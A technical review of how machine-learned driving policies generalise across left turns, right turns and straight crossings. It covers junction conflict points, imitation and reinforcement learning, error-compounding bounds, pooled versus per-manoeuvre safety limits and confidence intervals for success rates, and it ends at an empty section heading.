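# Generalisation of Safe Driving Policies Across Left Turns, Right Turns and Straight Crossings

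## What left turns, right turns and straight crossings ask of a driving policy

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns what the car observes into a planned path or a control action, such as steering or braking by a certain amount. Engineers once wrote most policies by hand, as rules. Many now come from machine learning, which fits them to recordings of human drivers or improves them by trial and error in a simulator.

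At a junction, the car that the policy drives (the ego vehicle) can turn left, turn right or cross straight. These manoeuvres differ in how much traffic the car meets and how it has to move, so a policy that has learned one may be unsafe in another. Generalisation is how well a learned system performs in situations outside its training.

### Counting the paths that cross

As an example, two roads cross at a right angle in a country that drives on the right, and each road has one lane in each direction. The ego vehicle arrives from the south, and other cars arrive from the west, north and east. Each vehicle may turn left, turn right or go straight, so there are twelve possible paths through the junction, three from each arm.

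When the ego vehicle turns left into the west arm, it crosses the paths of four streams of traffic: cars from the west going straight, cars from the west turning left, oncoming cars going straight, and cars from the east turning left. It then merges in its exit lane with cars from the east going straight and oncoming cars turning right.

If the car goes straight, it again crosses four streams of traffic: cars going straight from the west, cars going straight from the east, cars turning left from the east, and oncoming cars turning left. It also merges with two streams. If the car turns right, it crosses no other streams and only has to merge with cars going straight from the west and oncoming cars turning left.

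Road engineers have a standard way to check this count. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, defines a conflict point as a place where two traffic streams cross, merge or split, and regards crossing points as the more dangerous kind. Four arms with 4 + 4 + 0 crossings each give 32, but every crossing point lies on two paths and is counted twice, so there are really 16. Each exit lane collects three streams, which join at two points, and each entry lane splits into three streams at two points. That adds 8 merging and 8 diverging points, for a total of 32, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The US Federal Highway Administration publishes the same breakdown for a conventional four-way junction.

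By this count, a left turn and a straight crossing are equally hard. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a tie in *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning...* when they counted crossings and merges together, with six for a left turn, six for a straight crossing and two for a right turn. They still ranked the left turn hardest, because the car must also change direction and travels further through the middle of the junction.

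Where people drive on the left, the roles of left and right turns swap. Under *The Highway Code*, the British rules of the road, a driver turning right waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, and a driver turning left keeps close to the kerb. It also describes two ways for opposing right-turners to pass, in front of or behind each other. The standard count assumes the mirror image of the first, with opposing left-turners passing in front of each other. If the two cars pass behind each other instead, their paths cross as well.

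### Who yields, and for how long the car is exposed

Conflict points mark where paths could meet. Signals and right-of-way rules determine how many of them a driver has to worry about at any moment. When the north–south road has an ordinary green light, the cars from the east and west are waiting at red. A left turn and a straight crossing each cross four other paths, but the only conflict left for either is the one between left-turning cars and oncoming cars going straight. Section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code requires the left-turning driver to yield to every oncoming vehicle that is close enough to be a hazard at any time during the turn. The left-turning driver therefore has to find a gap, while the driver going straight should still look but can usually keep going.

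A green arrow removes even the conflict with oncoming cars, because a red light holds them. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* calls this a protected turn. An unprotected left turn crosses the path of oncoming cars with no signal phase to stop them, and it is the most common manoeuvre in research on junction driving. A driver turning right on green has lighter duties, mainly towards pedestrians and cyclists riding alongside.

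At intersections without signals, a driver entering from a side road with a stop sign has to wait for traffic on the main road, whether turning left, turning right or going straight. Where no road has priority, the first driver to arrive goes first, and drivers who arrive at the same time give way to whoever is on their right.

The 32 points leave out conflicts with pedestrians. The Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) counts 16 crossing conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians at a four-way junction. Each arm has four, one with cars entering the junction and one each with cars leaving it after a left turn, a right turn or a straight crossing. Under the usual signal plan, pedestrians get their walk signal at the same time as cars moving parallel to them get a green. A car turning left or right on an ordinary green therefore meets pedestrians on the arm it is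 turning into, while a car going straight does not if everyone obeys the lights.

Design manuals quantify the exposure to other cars. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) gives the gap in main-road traffic that a passenger car needs when starting from a stop on a side road as 7.5 seconds to turn left and 6.5 seconds to turn right or cross. With main-road traffic at 45 miles per hour, 7.5 seconds is about 150 metres of clear road, and 6.5 seconds about 130. The left-turner needs longer because it must clear the near lane, reach the far one and gather speed there before the next car arrives. The extra second is uncertain, because one study that the guidelines cite found that drivers accepted the same 6.5 seconds for both turns, and comparable studies gave mixed results. For a left turn off the main road across a single oncoming lane, TxDOT's *13.5 Intersection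 Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road design manual, sets 5.5 seconds and adds half a second for each further lane to cross.

The car must also see different things. A left turn out of a side road needs a view both ways along the main road, while for a right turn the cars that matter most come from the left. A left turn off the main road depends on the view ahead, which an opposing car waiting to turn can block. The New York City transport department's *Left Turn Pedestrian and Bicycle Crash Study* gives three reasons why left turns are more dangerous than right turns. Drivers can take them on a wider arc, which allows higher speeds and exposes pedestrians for longer. Parked cars and the pillar beside the windscreen hide part of the view. Left turns are also more demanding for the driver. Well-placed cameras would remove the obstruction caused by the pillar, but not the one caused by parked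 cars.

### Timing and steering

A driving policy needs two separate skills for these manoeuvres. The first is choosing when to go, which means watching the other cars, predicting where they will be, and deciding whether a gap is long enough. The second is steering along the right path from the entry lane into the correct exit lane. The National Academies' guidelines also separate these skills when they break a turn into steps for human drivers. Drivers judge the distance and speed of oncoming traffic before they steer into the turn and check the car's path and lane position.

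The three manoeuvres require different amounts of timing and steering. A straight crossing is nearly all timing, since the car hardly has to steer. A right turn needs little timing but has the tightest curve, close along the kerb. A left turn needs both skills, on a long arc through open space where there is often no kerb or lane marking to follow. A policy that has learned to cross straight should therefore bring some useful judgement of gaps to a left turn, but almost no useful steering.

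Poor timing and poor steering also cause different failures. A policy with poor timing hits another car or waits until the test runs out of time, while one with poor steering can fail even at an empty junction, by mounting the kerb, running wide or missing the exit. People misjudge timing too, and according to the National Academies, observers tend to underestimate by 20 to 40 percent how long an approaching vehicle will take to arrive.

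### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, a computer trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. The recording is a list of pairs, each with an observation $o_i$ (for example a camera image) and the action $a_i$ that the driver took. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $F$ so that its outputs come as close as possible to the driver's actions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

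where $\ell$ measures the size of the error. This works well for keeping to a lane. At a junction it breaks down, as Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, pointed out, because the image does not determine the action. Two drivers can see the same junction and go different ways. If half of them steer left and half steer right, and $\ell$ is the squared error, the output with the smallest average error is the midpoint, which is to drive straight ahead. No driver in the recording did that.

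To fix this, Codevilla and colleagues gave the policy an extra input, a navigation command $c_i$ that specifies which way to go at the next junction, so the policy becomes $F(o_i, c_i;\theta)$. In a real car, a route planner or a passenger supplies the command. They tried two ways of building it in. In the first, the network takes the command as another input alongside the image, but nothing forces the network to use it. In the second, the command selects between separate output branches, such as one for left turns and one for right turns, which all share the same image processing. The choice affects how much training on one manoeuvre can improve the others, because what a branch learns is used only for its own command.

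Reinforcement learning needs no recordings of human driving. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward signal, and training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) gave their policy +1 for getting through the junction, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step. A policy that waited out the full 20 seconds of a trial therefore lost 1 point, a tenth of the penalty for a crash. By choosing these values, the designer sets how bold the policy will be in front of oncoming traffic.

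Either way, training covers only some situations. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in the test. For example, there is a shift when a policy trains on left turns across one lane and is tested on two, or trains in light traffic and is tested in rush hour. Isele and colleagues created a shift on purpose by applying a policy trained on one manoeuvre to another with no further training, which is called direct transfer. Fine-tuning instead continues training on the new manoeuvre. A policy can also cause a shift itself, when small errors carry it into positions that no human driver in the recordings reached.

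### How researchers test a policy

An open-loop test scores the plan a policy makes from a recorded moment but doesn't carry it out, so the policy is never tested on the situations its plan would lead to. NAVSIM, the main benchmark developers use to compare camera-based driving models, scores a plan for the next four seconds made from a single recorded frame. For a left turn, that frame might show the junction as the human driver saw it, with the car already well positioned and pointing the right way.

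In a closed-loop test the policy drives, and each action changes what it observes next. If it enters the junction turned a few degrees too far, it has to correct the error or it ends up on the kerb. Recent simulators rebuild real streets from recorded data as photorealistic scenes and let a model drive through them for 20 to 100 seconds. Studies usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal without a collision or a time-out, though the exact rule varies.

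Policies differ even more in what they control. Isele and colleagues supplied the path through the junction and the position, heading and speed of the surrounding cars. In the simplest version of their system, the policy only chose between waiting and going, and it could not stop once it had started. Such a policy cannot miss a turn or run off the road, so its success rate measures only timing. Peng and colleagues' policy controls somewhat more. It picks a speed, a target point from a mapped route and sometimes a lane change, while a conventional controller steers.

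Models at the far end must produce the path themselves from camera images. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators. A model fails if it leaves the drivable area, does not take the turn, stalls, never reaches the junction or has a collision that is its own fault. Running a red light does not count as a failure. The pass rate mostly measures steering, and in about nine out of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle.

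Accordingly, the results differ widely. The 2017 wait-or-go policy of Isele and colleagues completed 99.99 percent of 10,000 simulated left turns. The six released models that Gao and colleagues tested nine years later passed 36 percent of their turns on average. The 2017 policy did not have to steer through the turn, so the lower later figure does not mean that driving policies got worse.

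## Theory: why skill in one manoeuvre may not carry over to another

Left turns, right turns and straight crossings are versions of one task. The car and its controls stay the same, while the traffic, the path and the goal change. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general way to describe such a family of tasks. Each task is a decision process: the car is in some state, the policy chooses an action, the car reaches a new state, and the policy receives a reward. A label that stays fixed throughout an attempt tells the tasks apart. In a video game the label could be the level. Here it is the manoeuvre $m$, which is left ($L$), right ($R$) or straight ($S$). Each manoeuvre has its own version of three things:

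- $p_m(s)$, the probability that an attempt starts in state $s$, where a state covers the position and speed of every vehicle
- $P_m(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- $r_m(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ on manoeuvre $m$ is the total reward it collects, on average, over the $T$ steps of an attempt:

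$$R_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_m(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If $w_m$ is the share of training attempts that belong to manoeuvre $m$, training searches for the policy with the highest value of

$$R_w(\pi) = w_L R_L(\pi) + w_R R_R(\pi) + w_S R_S(\pi)$$

If training includes no left turns, $w_L$ is zero and $R_L$ drops out of the objective. Two policies can then do equally well in training even if one turns left safely and the other drives into oncoming traffic.

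Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the return in training minus the return in testing. If the test replaces the training shares $w_m$ with $v_m$ and changes nothing else, the gap is $\sum_m (w_m - v_m) R_m(\pi)$. The gap is zero whenever the shares match, even if the policy turns left badly. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a policy is skilled, and Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is also likely to have no gap.

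A policy may also have been trained on each element of a situation but never on the combination. For example, it may have to turn left in heavy traffic after training only on straight crossings in heavy traffic and left turns on empty roads. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. It is harder if manoeuvre and traffic always varied together in training, because the policy could not learn that they can vary separately.

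### What changes, and what breaks

| What changes | Example | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| States visited ($p_m$ and the states that follow) | Halfway through a left turn, the car stands at an angle in the middle of the junction, where a car crossing straight never does | Steering, because the policy has no training examples from such positions |
| Behaviour of other traffic ($P_m$) | On an ordinary green light, oncoming left-turners wait for a car going straight, but oncoming cars going straight do not wait for a left-turner | Timing, because the policy sets off as if the others will give way |
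| Required path ($r_m$) | The same approach leads to three different exits | The choice of exit, even if the car drives smoothly |
| Information needed | A right turn out of a side road depends mostly on cars from the left, and a left turn on cars from both sides | Timing, because the policy has learned to disregard half of the view |

Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. Some systems also learn a separate model that predicts how the scene will develop. For these systems, *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bounds the drop in performance on a new task by the sum of two terms, one for errors in that model and one for errors in the policy.

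Other factors matter besides the manoeuvre. In Kirk and colleagues' driving example, a new location changes the starting states, different weather or light changes the observations, and a different road surface changes how the car responds.

### The weight of straight driving

In imitation learning, each manoeuvre is weighted by its share of the recorded frames. The training loss is $\sum_m w_m \mathcal{L}_m(\theta)$, where $w_m$ is now that share and $\mathcal{L}_m(\theta)$ is the average error on the frames of manoeuvre $m$.

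Suppose that 90 percent of frames show straight driving, 6 percent right turns and 4 percent left turns, and that the error is 0.10 on each. A change to the network that doubles the left-turn error to 0.20 adds only 0.004 to the loss. If the same change lowers the error on straight driving from 0.10 to 0.095, that reduces the loss by 0.0045. The total loss falls, so training will favour the change even though it doubles the error on left turns and improves straight driving by only 5 percent.

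Real recordings are skewed this way. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that going straight dominates even among NAVSIM's junction scenes. Another common dataset, nuScenes, includes many simple drives. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts that a planner with no view of the road could achieve competitive scores on nuScenes using only the car's own motion and the navigation command.

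A large enough network can fit every training frame, so it does not have to do worse on one manoeuvre to do better on another. It can still fail on new examples of a rare kind. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in 4,795 photographs, of which only 56 showed a waterbird against a land background. The network classified every training picture and 97.3 percent of the test pictures correctly, but only 60.0 percent of the test pictures in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A policy that reproduces every recorded left turn could fail at new ones in the same way.

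### How small errors grow

A policy that imitates well on recorded frames can still drive badly, because its own errors change what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on the damage that two of them had proved earlier. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

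$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because a mistake can happen at any step and its effects can last. Over $T$ steps, the chance of making at least one mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where nothing in the training limits its errors. In the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying this total by the chance of a mistake gives $T^2\epsilon$.

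For instance, a turn that takes 8 seconds at ten decisions per second has 80 steps. If the policy takes one wrong action in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes along the expert's path is 0.08, but the upper bound on the extra cost is 6.4. If the turn takes twice as long, the expected number of mistakes doubles to 0.16 and the bound quadruples to 25.6.

The bound is much lower if the car can recover. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert driving, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, as long as $\epsilon$ is measured in the states that the policy reaches. Their training procedure, DAgger, therefore collects expert actions in those states. On a straight road $u$ is small, since a car that drifts can steer back. In a junction it can be large, because there may be no room to correct a wide turn and no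 way to take back a decision to pull out. In simulation, Gao and colleagues found that models corrected drift on straight roads but could let a heading error grow inside a junction.

Theorists disagree about how fast imitation errors grow with task length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation can achieve linear growth too. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a network able to represent that expert, one set of parameters for all steps, and a loss based on the probability the network assigns to the expert's action. When they trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

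Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results assume an accuracy that policies cannot achieve with continuous actions. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so $\epsilon$ in the bound above is close to 1 and the bound is useless. They construct control problems in which the error of a smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself damps disturbances. The growth stays limited if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Policies that commit to several actions at once can also avoid exponential growth on these problems. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives growth of $2^H$ over $H$ steps for a policy that picks one action at a time, and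 a bound of about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for one that accurately predicts $k$ actions together. Over 20 steps, ignoring constants, these come to about a million for single actions and 3,125 for groups of four.

These are worst cases, and a car at a real junction may do much better. But they suggest why performance could drop most on left turns. A left turn takes more steps than a right turn, has fewer recordings than straight driving, and leaves less room to recover than a straight road.

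### How a policy can learn to ignore the command

Training does not guarantee that a policy uses its navigation command. A recorded driver about to turn left has usually already moved into the left lane and slowed down. The observation $o$ then reveals the command $c$, so $c = g(o)$ for some function $g$. A policy $F(o, c)$ that uses the command and a policy $F(o, g(o))$ that ignores it make identical predictions on every recorded frame, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when someone gives a different command in the same scene.

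*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Inferring the turn from the lane position is one such shortcut. Wu and colleagues attribute it partly to the data, because each recorded scene comes with a single command. One planner they tested disregarded more than 30 percent of the alternative commands.

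The branched network of Codevilla and colleagues ensures that the command affects the output. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) attributes this design to the tendency of networks to ignore an ordinary command input. But the left-turn branch still trains only on scenes in which a driver was about to turn left. If the command arrives while the car is in another lane, the branch must act on a view that was not in its training data.

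A related problem is causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, and never brakes for a pedestrian because the light is still off. The paper also reproduces an earlier experiment in a video game, in which a policy with access to the car's past path predicted held-out recordings better than one without. When the two policies drove, the one with access to the past path covered about half the distance, needed more human interventions and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied so widely that the difference between them is uncertain.

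A driving policy is especially prone to relying on the car's previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. On a straight road, repeating the last steering angle is nearly always right. It is wrong when a turn begins, but that lasts only a few frames. A car waiting for a gap has been still for many frames, so a policy that repeats its last action may never set off. An open-loop test can miss these failures. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused policies have low errors on recordings but drive poorly.

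### How a pooled safety limit can hide a dangerous manoeuvre

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems, because the policy meets the results of its own actions, but it needs a way to limit danger. A constrained decision process adds a limit to the objective. If $C_m(\pi)$ is the collision rate on manoeuvre $m$ and $d$ is the highest acceptable rate, a pooled version is

$$\max_\pi R_w(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m w_m C_m(\pi) \le d$$

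Suppose the limit is 2 percent and the policy performs as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Share of attempts | Collision rate | Collisions per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 80% | 0.5% | 40 |
| Right | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| Left | 8% | 18% | 144 |
| All | 100% | 1.96% | 196 |

The policy meets the pooled collision limit although it crashes in almost one left turn in five. Left turns make up 8 percent of the attempts and 73 percent of the collisions. If the collision rate for straight crossings fell to zero, the left-turn rate could rise to 23.5 percent without breaking the limit. Training may well push the policy towards riskier left turns, since waiting for a safe gap reduces reward and the pooled limit lets the policy save time where waits are longest.

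The result also depends on the route. If left turns rise to 16 percent of attempts and straight crossings fall to 72 percent, the same policy's collision rate is 3.36 percent, which exceeds the limit.

One alternative is to apply the limit at every moment, so that a safe straight crossing cannot make up for a dangerous left turn. *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) does this for all three manoeuvres. Its safety layer predicts how the policy's action will affect a danger signal based on the time to collision. If the signal would pass its limit, the layer substitutes the closest action that keeps it within bounds. The protection depends on the accuracy of the prediction, which treats the effect of an action as linear. The layer covers collisions with other vehicles but not leaving the road.

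### Separate limits and worst-group training

A designer can also set a limit for each manoeuvre, $C_m(\pi) \le d_m$. If each limit is 2 percent, the policy in the example fails. However, the designer has to choose the limits, and if the one for left turns is strict, the only policy that meets it may be one that waits until time runs out. Checking the limits also takes more driving, because only 80 of the 1,000 attempts in the example are left turns. Each limit still applies to an average, so a policy can meet the limit for left turns and still be dangerous when turning left in heavy traffic.

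Worst-group training needs no chosen limits. It replaces the average loss with the largest loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta \max_m \mathcal{L}_m(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues do this by keeping a weight for each group and raising it while that group's loss is high. A simpler method, reweighting, samples every group equally often, whether or not it is hard to learn. After tuning each method, they compared both with ordinary training on three classification tasks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

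| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether two sentences agree | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The method that produced these gains lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. It also needs a group label for every training example, which is easy to get for driving if the recordings include the navigation command. It also needs strong regularisation, such as stopping training early, to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Without regularisation, ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1 percent in the worst group of the hair task, because a network with no training errors does equally well on every group in its training data, leaving worst-group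 training nothing to improve.

None of these tasks involves driving, where a steering error changes every later frame. In bird classification, a mistake on one photograph does not affect the next. Worst-group imitation would give left turns more weight, but only in positions that human drivers reached. Separate collision limits for each manoeuvre apply to the policy's own driving, so they address the danger more directly, but they require many trials in a simulator.

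### What theory cannot predict

The theory gives reasons to worry about left turns, but it cannot predict which manoeuvre a particular policy will fail. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove a performance guarantee from the structure of the task family alone, because one can always construct a task that no earlier training prepares for. Guarantees need further assumptions, such as training and test tasks coming from the same distribution. Direct transfer from right turns to left turns breaks that assumption by design.

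The error bounds also don't show whether skill in one manoeuvre carries over to another. They limit how bad a policy can be, so a policy with a high bound on left turns may still turn left well, yet clip the kerb on every right turn. To calculate the tighter bound, an engineer would have to measure $\epsilon$ in the states that the policy reaches by itself. That requires letting it drive, and counting its failures would then be easier. Foster and colleagues concede that the assumptions in this field are "often too coarse" to explain what happens in practice.

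Theory also does not predict whether practice at one manoeuvre will help or harm another. Kirk and colleagues warn that better generalisation in some settings could mean worse generalisation in others. Training on more left turns might improve a policy's judgement of gaps in all manoeuvres, or it might worsen its right turns. The outcome depends on what the network reuses between the two, which the formal set-up does not describe.

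## How an average success rate can hide a weak manoeuvre

Engineers cannot predict from theory which manoeuvre a policy will fail, so they must test for it. They often report the results as a single success rate. If most attempts were straight crossings, that rate mainly reflects how well the policy handles them.

### Three ways to average

Suppose a policy makes 2,500 attempts at junctions, with these results.

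| Manoeuvre | Share of attempts | Attempts | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 80% | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |
| Right | 12% | 300 | 9 | 97% |
| Left | 8% | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 100% | 2,500 | 69 | 97.2% |

The pooled success rate divides all successes by all attempts. If $s_m$ is the success rate on manoeuvre $m$ and $w_m$ is its share of attempts, this comes to

$$\sum_m w_m s_m = 0.80 \times 0.99 + 0.12 \times 0.97 + 0.08 \times 0.80 = 0.972$$

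The equal-weight average is 92 percent, the mean of 99, 97 and 80 without weighting by share. The worst-manoeuvre rate is 80 percent. If the left-turn rate fell to 70 percent, the pooled rate would drop by 0.8 points, the equal-weight average by 3.3 and the worst-manoeuvre rate by 10.

The pooled rate is the right estimate of the share of junctions the car will get through, as long as its routes have the same mix of manoeuvres as the test. The equal-weight average gives rare manoeuvres more influence but can still hide a weak one, because rates of 100, 100 and 76 percent also average 92. The worst-manoeuvre rate cannot hide a weak manoeuvre, but it is no higher for the policy in the table than for one that fails a fifth of the time on every manoeuvre. It also tends to be too low in small tests, because the lowest measured rate is often low partly by chance. If a policy's true rate is 90 percent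 on all three manoeuvres and engineers test each one 50 times, the lowest measured rate will be about 86 percent on average.

A passenger cares about the whole trip. If outcomes are independent, a route with four of these left turns succeeds with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent, before counting the other junctions. Someone who knew only the pooled rate would calculate $0.972^4$ and expect 89 percent. Without independence, the success rate could range from 20 percent, if no trip had more than one failed turn, to 80 percent, if the failures all fell on the same trips, such as those in heavy rain.

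*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its policy averaged 0.907 out of 1 on 433 scenes in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route, and otherwise scores up to 1 depending on progress. Left turns were the weakest of the eight scene types, at 0.72. The 80 scenes with turns accounted for half of the lost score, which implies an average of about 0.75 in those scenes and 0.94 in the rest.

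Benchmarks average success rates in different ways. Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in 44 kinds of traffic situation, pools all its routes into one rate, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). NavSafe-∞, a test of dangerous events, averages within each type of event first, so every type counts equally, as *AutoAgent0* (2026) explains. The two methods give the same result when every category has the same number of attempts, as *Memory Without Curation* (2026) notes for robot tasks. But manoeuvres can still be weighted unequally when event types count equally, since left turns may appear in only a few of those types.

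### Equal scores, unequal turns

A benchmark score can also depend on skills that have little to do with turning. Gao and colleagues took 99 of the turns in their LaWanle benchmark from HUGSIM, a simulator with 436 scenarios. Two released models, garage and WA-JEPA, both score 0.46 on HUGSIM as a whole, but garage passes 51 percent of the HUGSIM turns and WA-JEPA passes 68 percent.

The HUGSIM score mostly measures how a model reacts to scripted traffic. The simulator inserts extra vehicles in 81 percent of the scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them into the model's car. A replay of the recorded human drive, which cannot react, scores 0.88 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them. Failed turns account for only 8 to 12 percent of the score the models lose, so a model could get much better at turning and raise its score only slightly.

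The turn rates come from separate runs that start shortly before each junction. In the full scenarios, the drive ends before the car reaches 38 to 53 percent of the turns, depending on the model, so the HUGSIM score does not reflect how the model would have handled them.

### When the mix decides the ranking

A change in the mix of manoeuvres can reverse the ranking of two policies by average success rate, even if neither policy changes. Below, policy A is the one from the first example, and policy B is slightly worse at straight crossings and right turns but much better at left turns.

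| Policy | Straight | Right | Left | Pooled rate, 80/12/8 mix | Pooled rate, 50/20/30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 97% | 80% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| B | 96% | 96% | 92% | 95.7% | 94.8% |

A has the higher average success rate on the first mix, and B has the higher rate on the second. If right turns stay at 12 percent of attempts, B's average is higher than A's once left turns exceed about 18 percent.

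Comparisons are even less reliable when each policy is tested on a different mix of manoeuvres. Suppose policy C succeeds at 98 percent of straight crossings, 96 percent of right turns and 78 percent of left turns, all lower than A's rates. If its developers test it on routes with 95 percent straight crossings, 3 percent right turns and 2 percent left turns, its pooled rate is 97.5 percent, higher than A's 97.2 percent. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

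The same problem arises with robot arms. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), one policy folded a shirt in 72 percent of trials and another in 80 percent. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that if one policy had happened to get more of the easy starts, it could have looked much better than the other.

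Developers who compare self-driving cars with human drivers try to keep the mix of driving the same for both. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) adjust the human crash rate to match where and when the automated cars drive. Their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026), compares its cars with people driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times. This removes much of the difference in exposure, but the share of left turns could still differ if the cars take different routes from human drivers through the same area.

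### How many attempts a rare manoeuvre needs

A measured rate is an estimate, and the fewer the attempts, the further it may be from the true rate. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, would capture the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The Wilson interval is a common choice for success rates. For a measured rate $\hat p$ over $n$ independent attempts, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

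$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In the first example, this gives intervals of 98.5 to 99.4 percent for straight crossings, 94.4 to 98.4 for right turns, 73.9 to 85.0 for left turns and 96.5 to 97.8 for the pooled rate. The straight-crossing and pooled rates are the most precise, but they provide little information about left turns.

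Small tests are much less precise. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of robot training, lists the Wilson intervals for ten trials. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from 49 to 94 percent, and ten successes with any rate above 72 percent. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give ten successes an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail. For rates near 0 or 100 percent, *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends Wilson intervals or an exact method.

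*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, advises at least 100 attempts per task for conclusions about single tasks. That narrows the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way for a success rate of 50 percent, and 6 points for a rate of 90 percent. If left turns make up 8 percent of attempts at junctions, 1,250 attempts are needed to include 100 left turns. Comparing two policies takes more, and *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 independent trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent. At the same 8 percent share, each policy would have to make 4,450 attempts at junctions to include 356 left turns.

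In a simulator, engineers can avoid much of this problem by choosing how many times to test each manoeuvre. If they split the 2,500 attempts equally, each manoeuvre gets about 833, and a left-turn success rate of 80 percent has an interval of about 77 to 83 percent. They can calculate the pooled rate for any real route by weighting the three rates by how often each manoeuvre occurs on it.

A policy that never fails a left turn in the test may still have a failure rate above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule for surgeons who have not yet seen a complication. After $n$ cases without one, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. The rule works because, if each attempt fails with probability $q$, all $n$ succeed with probability $(1-q)^n$, which drops to 5 percent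 when $q$ is about $3/n$.

By this rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent after 200 left turns without a failure. At that rate, about 6 percent of routes with four left turns would include a failure. To show that fewer than one left turn in 1,000 fails, engineers would need 3,000 left turns without a failure, which means 37,500 junction attempts in the 80/12/8 mix.

### Why repeated attempts at one junction count for less

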